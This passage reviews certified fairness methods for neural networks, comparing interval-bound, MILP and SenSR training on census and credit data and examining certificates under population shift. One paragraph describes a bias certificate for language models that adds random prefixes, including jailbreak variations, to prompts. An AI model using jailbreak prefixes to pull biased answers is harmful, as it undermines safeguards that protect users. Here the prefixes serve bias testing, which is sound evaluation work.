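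The table compares MTL-IBP with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses only an attack loss, while MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval loss. "Withstand attack" is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attack changes the pixels within the radius.

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MTL-IBP | Withstand attack, adversarial training | Withstand attack, MTL-IBP | Certified, MTL-IBP |
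|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.74% | 93.83% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 72.41% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.93% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 33.16% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On TinyImageNet, the share of images certified is less than one percentage point below the share on which the network withstands the attack. The verifier therefore certifies almost every image that could be certified, and looseness in the final check is no longer the main problem. The main drawback is accuracy, which is 12 points lower than with ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks also withstand the attack on more of these images, although adversarial training doesn't certify any of them.

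Without certified training, even networks of this size are impractical to verify. *CTBENCH* allowed the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image on the adversarially trained networks, and the verifier certified none of the first ten images. At 1,000 seconds each, 10,000 test images would take 116 days. If the network has to be verified, certified training can therefore save at least as much time as it adds.

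Certified training also makes attacks easier to run. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, networks trained with interval bounds had about a third as many neurons that could switch between on and off as networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training. Fewer switching neurons make the loss smoother, so a single search step can work about as well as a long search. A fairness penalty that combined F-IBP with a one-step search would add only one or two pairs of passes to each update.

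However, these results cover only changes that move each pixel separately within a fixed limit, so the set of allowed images is a box. *CTBENCH* leaves out other distances because no deterministic method of certified training scales to them. This progress therefore carries over to fairness only if a box fits the set of similar people reasonably well. LASSI, whose photograph encoder has about 28 million weights, uses random sampling instead of intervals.

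### Certificates for language models

Interval bounds are of little use for a whole language model, because the error builds up over dozens of layers. Even if each of 32 layers made the interval only twice as wide as necessary, the final interval would be about four billion times too wide. Fairness certificates for language models therefore rely on sampling, and researchers compute them after training.

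Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed one such approach, LLMCert-B, in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. It starts with a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. It then draws a random prefix, such as a string of tokens or a variation on a known jailbreak, adds it to every prompt, and checks the model's responses for bias. Repeating this with new prefixes gives a confidence interval for the probability that the responses to the whole set are unbiased.

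Suppose 50 random prefixes produce no biased responses. The lower limit of the standard exact 95% interval is then

0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929.

According to the certificate, at least 92.9% of prefixes from this distribution lead to unbiased responses, so up to 7.1% could still lead to biased ones. Raising this lower bound to 99.9% would take about 3,700 prefixes without a failure, or about 7,400 responses with two prompts per set. The number of samples does not depend on model size, but a larger model takes longer to produce each response.

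This guarantee limits how often biased responses occur under one chosen distribution of prompts, whereas F-IBP limits the worst difference inside a box. The 92.9% would therefore not apply to an attacker who searches for harmful prefixes instead of drawing them at random. The result also depends on whatever judges the responses. If the judge missed subtle stereotypes, the certificate would be too favourable, however many samples one takes.

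A developer could use the biased responses to fine-tune the model, but that would be heuristic debiasing, and the old certificate would not cover the new model. A valid new certificate requires fresh samples, because the developer has already trained on the old ones.

Another option is to train a small classifier with F-IBP on the output of a frozen language model, as Yurochkin and Sun did with SenSR and BERT. The interval passes would run only through the small classifier, so training would still take little compute. But the certificate would cover distances between representations, not texts. With BERT's 768 numbers, a linear score can also change up to 28 times as much within the box as within the ball of similar representations, compared with about six times for Adult's 40 features.

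## Fairness gained and accuracy lost

Two papers compare certified training directly with SenSR, and both report much smaller certificates for the certified methods. Compared with networks that leave out the sensitive columns, the certified methods lose about two to twelve percentage points of accuracy. It is harder to tell how much fairer the networks are, because a certificate also shrinks when the bound gets tighter or all the scores move closer together.

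### The solver against SenSR

Benussi and colleagues trained small networks in three ways: without the sensitive columns, with SenSR and with their solver-based penalty. They ran the same MILP verifier on each network for up to three minutes, at a radius of 0.2. The table shows average results for the three classification tasks. The certificate bounds the global violation, and the equalised odds gap compares true and false positive rates between groups.

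| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certificate | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Columns removed | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 | 0.663 |
| Adult | SenSR | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.063 | 0.550 |
| Adult | MILP | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 | 0.600 |
| Credit | Columns removed | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| Credit | SenSR | 74.3% | 68.7% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Credit | MILP | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
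| German | Columns removed | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.090 | 0.384 |
| German | SenSR | 70.5% | 71.9% | 0.107 | 0.295 |
| German | MILP | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.002 | 0.304 |

MILP training has the smallest certificate on all three data sets, and its balanced accuracy is at least as high as SenSR's. SenSR's certificates are about 10, 3 and 53 times as large as MILP's. For a larger network with 100 neurons on Adult, SenSR's certificate was 0.042 and MILP's was 0.0007, a ratio of 58.

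Benussi and colleagues also report a far larger improvement for networks with more than one hidden layer, where MILP training beat SenSR by an average factor of 27,739. Their main comparison includes only eight such networks per method, two sizes on each of four data sets, so a single extreme ratio can produce this average. For example, seven ratios of 50 and one of 221,562 would average 27,739. At least one ratio must have been 27,739 or more. If SenSR's certificate for that network was 0.063, the MILP certificate was at most 0.000002, which is below the solver's precision of 0.00001. The ratios of the averages are a better guide to the typical improvement.

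Even those ratios are uncertain for Credit. When Benussi and colleagues retrained a network of eight neurons with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the certificate on Credit was 0.22 for SenSR and 0.12 for MILP. Certificates cannot be negative, so at least one of the five MILP runs must have produced one above 0.2, while the table's average is 0.008. The MILP results varied much less on Adult and German credit, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.002.

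How much accuracy is lost depends on the measure. Predicting that everyone in Adult is a low earner would be right 76% of the time, and both SenSR and MILP are less accurate than that. But their balanced accuracy is far above the 50% that this rule would get. The averages imply that the MILP networks identified about 85% of high earners and 67% of low earners, compared with 50% and 94% for the networks without the sensitive columns. Benussi and colleagues suggest that the fairness terms counteract the class imbalance. Sampling the two classes equally during training would have a similar effect without any fairness terms.

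SenSR was also at a disadvantage in two ways. It probably trained for only a few hundred batches, far fewer than in its original experiments. The verifier also checks a box that includes some people beyond the radius. MILP training searches that same box, while SenSR penalises distance, so only MILP training prepares the network for all the people the verifier checks.

### Interval penalties on census tasks

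Wicker and colleagues compared their three penalties with SenSR on larger networks with two layers of 256 neurons. They used three tasks from Folktables, a collection of US census tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built as a successor to the Adult data (*Retiring Adult*, 2021). The tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Income), has a job (Employ) or has public health insurance (Coverage).

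In the table, "certificate" is the average local certificate for 1,000 people from the test set, computed with interval bounds at a radius of 0.05. The results come from the published version of the paper by Wicker and colleagues, and the first row uses the nationwide 2018 rates from Ding and colleagues.

| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: certificate | Employ: accuracy | Employ: certificate | Coverage: accuracy | Coverage: certificate |
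|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for everyone | 63.1% | 0 | 56.7% | 0 | 70.2% | 0 |
| Gender column removed | 82.0% | 0.999 | 80.9% | 0.891 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 74.3% | 0.247 | 70.9% | 0.538 |
| F-IBP | 77.1% | 0.076 | 74.3% | 0.040 | 69.9% | 0.162 |
| L-DIF | 76.3% | 0.035 | 73.8% | 0.025 | 69.8% | 0.101 |
| U-DIF | 72.5% | 0.002 | 72.4% | 0.000 | 68.1% | 0.000 |

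F-IBP seems to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Compared with SenSR, it makes the certificate 12 times smaller on Income while lowering accuracy by 1.1 points, and six times smaller on Employ with no loss of accuracy. U-DIF nearly eliminates the local violation but lowers accuracy on Income by another 4.6 points. Wicker and colleagues also report that the distributional certificates fall in the same order.

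On Income, the network without the gender column beats the constant rule by 18.9 points, F-IBP by 14.0 and U-DIF by 9.4, so U-DIF loses half of the network's gain over the constant rule. On Coverage, none of the three penalties yields accuracy as high as the nationwide majority rate. That rate may not match the sample Wicker and colleagues used, because it can differ by state and year. Even so, the best network beats a constant rule by only about two points on Coverage, which makes the task a poor test of how much accuracy is lost by training for fairness.

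Each method also appears with a single setting and no error bars. Wicker and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and only for accuracy. With one point per method, the results don't show whether a weaker U-DIF penalty could match F-IBP's accuracy with a smaller certificate.

### Unfair networks and loose bounds

SenSR's score of 0.895 on Income does not show that SenSR networks treat similar people very differently. Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, and F-IBP trains the network to make them tight. Scoring both methods by the interval bound therefore favors F-IBP both for treating people more equally and for being easier to certify.

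The results of Benussi and colleagues suggest how large the second effect could be. On Adult, which resembles Income, their near-exact verifier gave SenSR networks an average certificate of 0.063. That is about a fourteenth of the average local certificate on Income, 0.895, even though it bounds the worst violation for any possible pair and uses four times the radius. The comparison is rough because their networks were much smaller and the two papers define distance differently, but real unfairness probably doesn't explain most of the 0.895.

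Removing the sensitive columns seems to work poorly under both methods, at least for income. The near-exact certificate on Adult was 0.848, so a loose bound is unlikely to be the main problem there. On German credit, however, removing the columns gave 0.090, slightly better than SenSR. This seems inconsistent with Benussi and colleagues' statement that every network trained this way exceeds 0.5 at a radius of 0.25, which is only slightly larger.

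Wicker and colleagues could have separated the two effects by listing their attack's lower bound next to each certificate. If the attack found 0.05 on the SenSR network and the certificate was 0.895, most of the difference would be uncertainty about the network. If it found 0.80 on a pair that was similar under the original distance, the network would be unfair. Ruoss and colleagues, like Khedr and Shoukry, avoid much of this problem by using an exact verifier.

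### The same methods run by other researchers

Zhang and Sun reran LCIFR, MILP and U-DIF alongside ordinary training and their own method. They measured fairness with a flip test, which changes only the sensitive attribute of each person in the test set and counts how often the decision stays the same. The test doesn't use a bound, so a loose bound can't distort the result, but it ignores features correlated with the sensitive attribute, such as career breaks.

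The results in the table come from Zhang and Sun. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of decisions that stayed the same, both in per cent. The "one decision" column gives the approximate accuracy of making the same decision for everyone.

| Data set (attribute) | One decision | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (age) | 75 | 83.3 / 96.8 | 83.1 / 100 | 76.2 / 92.8 | 82.1 / 100 | 83.2 / 100 |
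| Adult (race) | 75 | 83.3 / 96.6 | 83.2 / 100 | 78.2 / 99.2 | 83.2 / 100 | 83.2 / 100 |
| Adult (gender) | 75 | 83.3 / 96.4 | 83.1 / 100 | 83.1 / 94.7 | 83.2 / 99.7 | 83.2 / 100 |
| Bank (age) | 88 | 89.0 / 84.2 | 88.5 / 99.9 | 88.0 / 96.9 | 87.9 / 100 | 88.5 / 100 |
| German (age) | 70 | 75.5 / 88.5 | 74.5 / 100 | 75.0 / 83.5 | 70.5 / 100 | 75.5 / 100 |
| German (gender) | 70 | 75.5 / 87.0 | 75.0 / 100 | 75.0 / 90.0 | 70.5 / 100 | 75.0 / 100 |
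| Compas (race) | 56 | 72.5 / 90.1 | 66.4 / 100 | 56.0 / 95.7 | 55.4 / 100 | 67.8 / 100 |
| Health (gender) | 68 | 80.7 / 64.1 | 80.9 / 99.1 | 70.1 / 96.6 | 68.9 / 100 | 80.7 / 100 |
| Law School (gender) | 74 | 84.4 / 25.6 | 84.4 / 51.1 | 75.7 / 98.6 | 84.0 / 90.4 | 84.4 / 100 |

Zhang and Sun's own method performs best overall, but the table doesn't include the obvious alternative of deleting the sensitive column. That would score 100% on every row by construction, probably with little loss of accuracy. The table also leaves out heuristic methods such as SenSR, so it compares certified methods only with each other and with ordinary training.

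Some of the fairness figures may count successful proofs of fairness rather than decisions that stayed the same in a flip test. For ordinary training, the values for German credit (age), Health and Law School are 88.5, 64.1 and 25.6, exactly the certified shares that Ruoss and colleagues published for their baseline when similar people could differ only in certain categorical features. LCIFR's 51.1 on Law School also matches the certified share they published.

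The Law School figure is also implausible as a flip rate. If changing the gender reversed 74.4% of decisions and the network was still 84.4% accurate, at least 79% of those decisions would have to be correct for the recorded gender and wrong for the other, so gender would have to predict outcomes extraordinarily well.

The network architecture may also have hurt the certified methods. Zhang and Sun used five hidden layers that narrow from 64 neurons to four, while Wicker and colleagues developed U-DIF on two wide layers. Interval bounds loosen quickly with depth, so the same penalty weight could push a deep network much harder towards uniform scores than a shallow one. Zhang and Sun give one learning rate and one batch size and mention no tuning of the fairness penalties.

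### Near-constant decisions

A classifier can earn a strong fairness certificate by giving everyone the same score, but the certificate is then worthless. Ruoss and colleagues saw this when they set LCIFR's fairness weight too high. On the Crime data set, accuracy stayed roughly constant up to a weight of 10, but above that the classifier defaulted to predicting the majority class. They saw the same trend on their other data sets.

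U-DIF probably also gave nearly everyone the same decision in several of Zhang and Sun's experiments. Its accuracy was 55.37% on Compas and 68.93% on Health, close to the 55.6% and 68.0% of their barely trained starting networks, which probably gave everyone the same decision. On German credit, U-DIF scored 70.5%, and predicting good credit for everyone would score 70%. On the bank-marketing data, about 88% of clients declined the offer, so predicting that everyone declines would be about 88% accurate. U-DIF scored slightly below that, and ordinary training scored less than a point above it. In all these cases, no decision changed in the flip test, which is also what would happen if everyone got the same decision.

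On Adult and Law School, by contrast, U-DIF's accuracy was well above the majority rate, so its fairness did not come from giving everyone the same prediction. On Adult, it lost at most about one point of accuracy.

Majority rates are useful baselines only if they refer to the same labels as the accuracies they are compared with. *Reranking individuals* (2024) reports that 88.97% of people in its version of the law school data passed the bar exam. Zhang and Sun also say they predict bar passage, but at that rate, always predicting a pass would be more accurate than every method in their table. Their label was probably different, because their starting network had an accuracy of 73.7%, the same as the majority rate in the test data of Ruoss and colleagues. For Compas, the majority rate is 52.16% in *Reranking individuals* and 55.6% in the data of Ruoss and colleagues.

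Accuracy near the majority rate does not prove that a network gives everyone the same decision. MILP reached only 56.0% accuracy on Compas, but 4.3% of its decisions changed with race, so they cannot all have been the same. U-DIF's 68.1% on Coverage is also near the majority rate, but Wicker and colleagues report in their appendix an equalised odds gap of 0.064 for that network, and a constant rule would have a gap of zero. Balanced accuracy or the share of positive decisions would show directly whether a network is constant, but neither Wicker and colleagues nor Zhang and Sun report them.

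A tiny local certificate is also possible without constant decisions, because many features take only the values 0 and 1. Let x be 1 for applicants with a degree and 0 for everyone else, and suppose the network computes

v = max(0, 1 − 2 · max(0, x − 0.1)) and score = 0.9 − 0.8v.

Applicants with a degree get a score of 0.9, and the others get 0.1. If the box lets x move by 0.05, v cannot change for either group, so both certificates are zero. This may help explain how U-DIF reached 0.002 on Income while still predicting fairly well. It also shows a weakness, since a network could use a gender column in the same way and keep a perfect local certificate.

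### Near-constant scores

Another way to get a small certificate leaves every decision unchanged. Take any network f and move all its scores towards the threshold of 0.5:

g(x) = 0.5 + t · (f(x) − 0.5), with t between 0 and 1.

Everyone stays on the same side of the threshold, so accuracy, balanced accuracy and the flip test do not change. But every difference in score is multiplied by t, and so is the certificate. On Income, the network without the gender column had an accuracy of 82.0% and a certificate of 0.999. With t = 0.002, its accuracy would still be 82.0%, but its certificate would be 0.002, the same as that of U-DIF, which had an accuracy of only 72.5%.

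Shrinking the scores makes them useless as probabilities, since someone almost certain to repay would get 0.501, and it doesn't make any decision fairer. During training, shrinking raises the prediction loss but lowers the fairness penalty, so a large penalty weight could still cause it. Measuring accuracy alone would not show that the scores had lost this information.

Zhang and Sun's results for MILP fit this explanation. MILP training limits differences in score, yet in three of the nine rows it left more decisions that depend on the sensitive attribute than ordinary training did. For German credit, 16.5% of decisions changed with age after MILP training, compared with 11.5% after ordinary training. If the penalty pushed many scores close to 0.5, tiny differences could reverse decisions. A poorly chosen distance could have the same effect, so the published figures are not enough to confirm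 the cause.

Comparing networks at equal log loss, which penalises scores that are poor probabilities, would expose the problem. Dividing each certificate by the standard deviation of the scores across applicants would also expose it, because t would cancel out and the shrunken network would get the same result as the original.

### A wider definition of similarity costs more

Accuracy losses differ partly because experiments impose different fairness requirements. Ruoss and colleagues applied LCIFR under two similarity rules. The narrow rule counts people as similar if they differ only in certain categorical features, such as gender or race. The wide rule also allows small differences in every numerical feature.

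| Data set | Accuracy change, narrow rule | Certified, narrow rule | Accuracy change, wide rule | Certified, wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.2 points | 100% | −2.0 points | 97.6% |
| Compas | +0.7 points | 100% | −1.9 points | 75.6% |
| Crime | −0.5 points | 100% | −2.9 points | 63.3% |
| German | −0.5 points | 100% | −6.0 points | 95.5% |

Enforcing fairness under the narrow rule reduces accuracy very little on these data sets, which agrees with Zhang and Sun's results for LCIFR on Adult and German credit. But this is also the case in which deleting columns works perfectly. The wide rule should reduce accuracy more because it restricts how the network can use legitimate numerical features.

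The loss of accuracy also depends on how the label is defined. In Adult, the label records whether someone earned more than $50,000, which was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other thresholds and applied three group fairness methods to boosted trees. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Certified training has not been tested this way, but results on Adult may understate its loss of accuracy too.

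### Effects on group fairness

Training for individual fairness has mixed effects on the gaps between groups. Wicker and colleagues measured demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, which compares how often each group's qualified members get a positive decision. They conclude that their training improves group fairness more often than not.

That is true in comparison with SenSR: across three penalties, three data sets and three measures, the gap was smaller than SenSR's in 24 of 27 cases. But compared with the baseline network, which was trained by ordinary gradient descent, the gap was smaller in only ten cases and larger in 17. U-DIF was the best of the three penalties, with a smaller gap than the baseline in five of nine cases.

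Coverage accounts for nine of the 17 setbacks. There, the penalties raised the parity gap from the baseline's 0.006 to between 0.028 and 0.033, and the equalised odds gap from 0.023 to between 0.064 and 0.070. On Income, U-DIF reduced the parity gap from 0.074 to zero but increased the equalised odds gap from 0.027 to 0.094. On Employ, U-DIF improved all three measures.

Wicker and colleagues also compared the average local violation between men and women. With U-DIF the difference was zero on all three tasks, but this is almost guaranteed when the violations themselves are close to zero.

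Benussi and colleagues also found no clear winner between MILP and SenSR on equalised odds. MILP had the smaller gap on Credit, and SenSR had the smaller gap on Adult and German credit. Even the best gap on Adult was 0.550, so a network can have a global certificate of 0.006 and still make very different kinds of errors for different groups.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment compares certified training with a heuristic at equal accuracy, with equal tuning and one verifier that is nearly exact for both. The German credit result of Benussi and colleagues comes closest. SenSR and MILP had the same balanced accuracy (71.9%), learning rate and number of epochs, and the same verifier gave certificates of 0.107 for SenSR and 0.002 for MILP. But the test set had only 200 people, and the shared settings may suit one method better than the other. On Employ, F-IBP and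 SenSR had equal accuracy, but the interval bound favours F-IBP.

For group fairness, Cruz and Hardt have made such a comparison on Folktables tasks, including Income, Employ and Coverage. A version for individual fairness would train the same small network with each of SenSR, SenSeI, F-IBP, U-DIF and MILP, using the same distance and radius. It would choose settings on validation data and plot the violation against both balanced accuracy and log loss. Each point would need an attack result as well as a certificate, so that readers could see how much of the difference between methods is real.

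Such a study should also include the alternatives that take little compute: deleting the sensitive columns, projecting out the sensitive directions and shrinking the scores. On small networks, the final check would take only minutes, but MILP training could take hours for each new setting.

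## Tests on other states and later years

Most experiments on certified fairness use test data from the same population as the training data. Wicker and colleagues also tested a change of population by training networks on census records from California and comparing the distributional certificates with values calculated for other populations. In every comparison in their main table, the certificate was at least as high as the value for the new population. But both numbers come from interval arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence of how fairly the networks actually treated people in those populations.

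### Training in California, checking elsewhere

The experiment uses three Folktables tasks: Income, Employ and Coverage. Ding and colleagues built Folktables with a separate data set for every state and year, which makes it easy to train on one population and test on another. The tasks cover different people. Income includes only people over 16 who work and earn at least $100 a year, while Coverage includes only people under 65 with incomes below $30,000.

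The test has four steps.

1. Train a network on data from California.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the records of different pairs of states, and use these distances to choose the radius γ.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the average violation in the worst population within γ.
4. Compute the average local certificate for people in each of the other states, and compare it with the two bounds.

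In the plots for each task, the lower bound closely follows the highest value observed in any state. The upper bound lies above that value, and Wicker and colleagues call this bound "reasonably tight", especially for networks trained with a distributional penalty.

The largest distances between states were about 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage. When each category has its own column, these distances are like changing one attribute, such as occupation, for about 11% of people in Employ and 28% in Coverage.

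The radius used in the plots is not entirely clear. The text refers to worst-case distances and to bounds for each observed distance, but the caption gives the upper quartile. If γ is the upper quartile, a quarter of all pairs of states are further apart than γ.

The share could be higher for a network trained on California, because the only relevant distances are the 49 between California and the other states. Those are just 4% of the 1,225 pairs that the 50 states form, so if California is unusual, many or even all of its distances could exceed the upper quartile.

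### Certificates compared with observed shifts

The main results table uses a fixed radius of γ = 0.1 and a similarity radius of δ = 0.05. "Observed" is the highest average local certificate in any shifted population. "Certified" is the upper bound for every population within γ, computed from 1,000 people in the test set.

| Training | Income: observed | Income: certified | Employ: observed | Employ: certified | Coverage: observed | Coverage: certified |
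|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column removed | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.300 | 0.639 | 0.865 | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.178 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| U-DIF | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

The certificate is never below the observed value, but the gap varies. For L-DIF on Coverage, the certificate is 0.136 and the worst observed value is 0.128. For U-DIF on Income, the certificate is 0.042, which is 21 times the observed value of 0.002. Despite this gap, a bank that accepts an average violation of 0.05 could still use the certificate.

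The table also shows that certificates can be larger in shifted populations, so a certificate for the original population is not enough. On Coverage, U-DIF's average local certificate rose from 0.000 on the original test set to 0.042 in the worst shifted population. On Employ, F-IBP's rose from 0.040 to 0.090.

The close match for L-DIF on Coverage may be partly luck. If each average covers 1,000 people and the individual values have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling alone can produce a difference of almost 0.009, slightly more than the actual difference of 0.008.

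The radius matters more, because some states are up to 0.4 apart on Coverage and a certificate for γ = 0.1 isn't guaranteed to hold for all of them. It did hold in this test, probably because real shifts don't concentrate on the people for whom the network is least fair.

The published figures allow a rough upper limit for larger shifts. If the Wasserstein distance uses p = 1, the worst average is a concave function of γ, so it rises fastest at the start. L-DIF's value on Coverage rises by 0.035, from 0.101 at γ = 0 to 0.136 at γ = 0.1. By γ = 0.4 it can rise by at most four times as much, to 0.241. The same calculation gives at most 0.284 for U-DIF. Both limits assume that the optimiser found the true maximum at γ = 0.1.

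All these figures are averages, so with a certificate of 0.136, up to 27% of people in a covered population could have a violation of 0.5 or more.

### Shifts between survey years

Wicker and colleagues also count a different survey year as a shift, and their census data run from 2015 to 2021. The table gives only the highest value across all shifts, so it doesn't show whether it came from another state or another year.

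Later survey years are probably an easier test than other states. *Retiring Adult* reports that group fairness was more stable over time than across states. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared census data from 2014 and 2018 within the same state and found that the label was more likely to have shifted than any of the features. A shift in the label would not affect a certificate of individual fairness, which depends only on the features.

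### What the observed values measure

The observed values are average F-IBP certificates for people in the new population, not measurements of unfair treatment, and the true violations may be much smaller.

The distributional certificate applies the same interval calculation to larger boxes, so it must be at least as high as the observed value if γ covers the shift, the boxes are correct and the optimiser finds the maximum. This is true however loose the intervals are. On Income, the network without the gender column has an observed value of 0.999 and a certificate of 1.000, which nearly match but give no information about its fairness.

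The test is still a useful check on the implementation. The published optimiser can stop below the maximum, and the published boxes can fail to contain a shifted applicant. Either error could have put a certificate below an observed value, but neither did here. The test also suggests that allowing for shifts doesn't make the bound far too loose, at least for L-DIF.

The match between the lower bound and the observed values is harder to interpret. The lower bound comes from an attack on an artificial population chosen to be as bad as possible, while each observed value is an upper bound for a real population. Suppose the true average violation is 0.02 in Texas and 0.06 in the worst population within γ. The attack might give 0.05 for the worst population, and interval arithmetic might give 0.05 for Texas. The two numbers would match, but neither would be close to the true value for Texas.

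Running an adversarial attack on the records of each state's real residents, using the original fair distance, would give a lower bound on how unfairly the network treats them. The gap between this bound and the upper bound from the interval certificate would show how precisely the unfairness in each state is known.

### Setting the radius without data from the new population

To estimate γ as Wicker and colleagues did, a bank needs records from the state where it plans to lend. With those records, it can compute the local certificate for each person and average the results, so it has little need for the Wasserstein ball. The "observed" columns contain these averages, which are never higher than the certificates. The records don't need to include repayment outcomes, so a bank could start as soon as the first applications arrive.

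The distributional certificate is most useful before any such data exist, when its radius must be set without them. Wicker and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to set it.

A bank could measure the distance between its applicant distributions in past years, or between those in the regions it already serves, and use the largest. If the next shift comes from the same process as k past shifts, the chance that it exceeds all of them is at most 1/(k + 1), or 5% with 19 past shifts. If the bank uses the upper quartile instead of the largest distance, the chance that the next shift exceeds it is about 25%. A recession or a new law may produce a shift unlike the earlier ones, and these probabilities then no longer apply.

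The chosen radius also needs to be tested on populations that weren't used to choose it. With Folktables, for example, one could train on California, choose the radius using a few other states and check the certificate on the rest.

A bank could also find the largest γ for which the certificate stays within its limit, instead of committing to one radius. If the limit is 0.05, U-DIF on Income passes at γ = 0.1, with a certificate of 0.042. The bank would then monitor how far its applicants have moved from the original sample and review the network before that distance reaches 0.1.

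Global certificates need no radius. Benussi and colleagues' solver bounds the violation for every valid input, so its certificate of 0.006 for small networks on Adult holds for any mix of those inputs. The certificate fails to cover only people whose values fall outside the range the solver searched. For networks small enough for the solver, this is a much stronger guarantee under population shift than a Wasserstein ball provides.

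### Noise in the measured distance

The distance between two populations is hard to estimate even with plenty of records, because two random samples from the same population are also some distance apart, and that distance can be large when there are many features.

Suppose people have ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we sample 1,000 of them. A ten-dimensional ball of radius r has a volume of about 2.55 · r¹⁰, so balls of radius 0.42 around the 1,000 people fill at most 44% of the space. More than half of any new people are therefore over 0.42 away from everyone in the sample, and the average distance to the nearest sampled person is at least 0.23. A second sample from the same population would appear to have shifted by more than 0.23, which is above the largest distance between states on Employ.

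Halving this error would take about 1,000 times as many people for Income, which has 10 features. That factor doubles with each extra feature, so it is about 131,000 for Employ (17 features) and 524,000 for Coverage (19). Real census data are less extreme than this example because most features are categories and many are correlated, so people resemble each other more.

Sampling noise makes the measured distance too large on average. A bank that uses this distance to set the radius will tend to choose a larger radius than necessary, which is safe but loosens the certificate. The distance between two random halves of California's records would show how large the noise is. If the halves are 0.12 apart and Texas is 0.15 from California, most of the measured distance to Texas may be noise.

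The radius also has to account for sampling error, because the ball is centred on the observed sample rather than the population. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) addresses the same problem in audits of group fairness. An auditor can compute the worst case only around the sample, so the paper examines how large the radius must be, given the sample size, for the result to hold in the real population. For individual fairness, it is usually more efficient to use γ only for the shift and add a separate allowance for sampling error, as the dual bound permits.

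### When the fair distance no longer fits

The certificate assumes that the fair distance identifies similar people in the new population as well as it did in the old one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) gives an example of how this assumption can fail. In the example, two people count as similar if their differences in education and income add up to less than 0.1. A man's education and income both have a value of 1, and his underlying talent for education increases by 0.05.

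If his education rises by 0.05 and has no effect on income, the total difference is 0.05 and he still counts as similar to his earlier self. If each unit of education adds two units of income, his income also rises by 0.1. The total difference is then 0.15, so he no longer counts as similar, even though his education rose by the same amount.

Gender makes a larger difference. In the first population, it affects neither education nor income, so a woman with the same talents as the man is at distance 0 from him. In the second, it affects both, and she is at distance 4. The fixed distance therefore matches the two people only in the first population.

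A learned distance can fail in the same way. In the loan example, the sensitive direction in California is (0.8, −0.6) for length of career break and weekly hours. Suppose it is (0.6, −0.8) in another state. A man and a woman there who differ by this vector should count as equal, but the Californian distance puts them 0.28 apart, so a certificate at δ = 0.05 doesn't cover them. Checking more residents of that state with the old distance would not reveal the problem. The bank would have to relearn the distance and recompute the certificate.

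### Fair scores can still be inaccurate

A certificate can hold in a new state while the network's predictions become much worse, because the certificate compares scores only with each other, not with outcomes. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes training on California and predicting Coverage in eight states. Florida, Georgia and Texas had much lower coverage rates than the other five, and these were the states where the proposed method did poorly on the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance.

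If similar people in Texas receive similar scores that are all too high, the violation is still zero. Wicker and colleagues report accuracy on the test set, so their main table does not show how much accuracy the networks lost elsewhere.

### Other tests of individual fairness under shift

No one appears to have independently replicated the California experiment, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a certificate of individual fairness on a shifted population. Zhang and Sun retrained networks with U-DIF, but they ran their flip test on people from the same data sets they used for training.

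*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test, though without certificates. It studies models for cases where several institutions each hold some of a person's features. Its method, SCC-VFL, simulates a change in a protected attribute by editing features that may legitimately depend on it, and penalises any change in the prediction. The paper measures how often these edits changed a decision, first with the same mix of groups in training and testing and then with different mixes.

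The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, averaged over 30 runs. "Other methods" shows the range across the four methods compared with SCC-VFL.

| Data set (attribute) | Other methods, same mix | Other methods, shifted mix | SCC-VFL, same mix | SCC-VFL, shifted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (age) | 0.68–1.56 | 6.24–8.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Heart disease (sex) | 9.13–12.60 | 0.83–15.21 | 2.11 | 0.05 |
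| Compas (race) | 0.55–0.66 | 0.34–0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| California income (race) | 0.32–0.79 | 0.47–1.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

On German credit, the shift made the other methods several times less stable, while SCC-VFL's stability barely changed. But a shift is not always harmful. On the heart disease data, three of the four other methods changed fewer decisions after the shift, and on Compas all four did.

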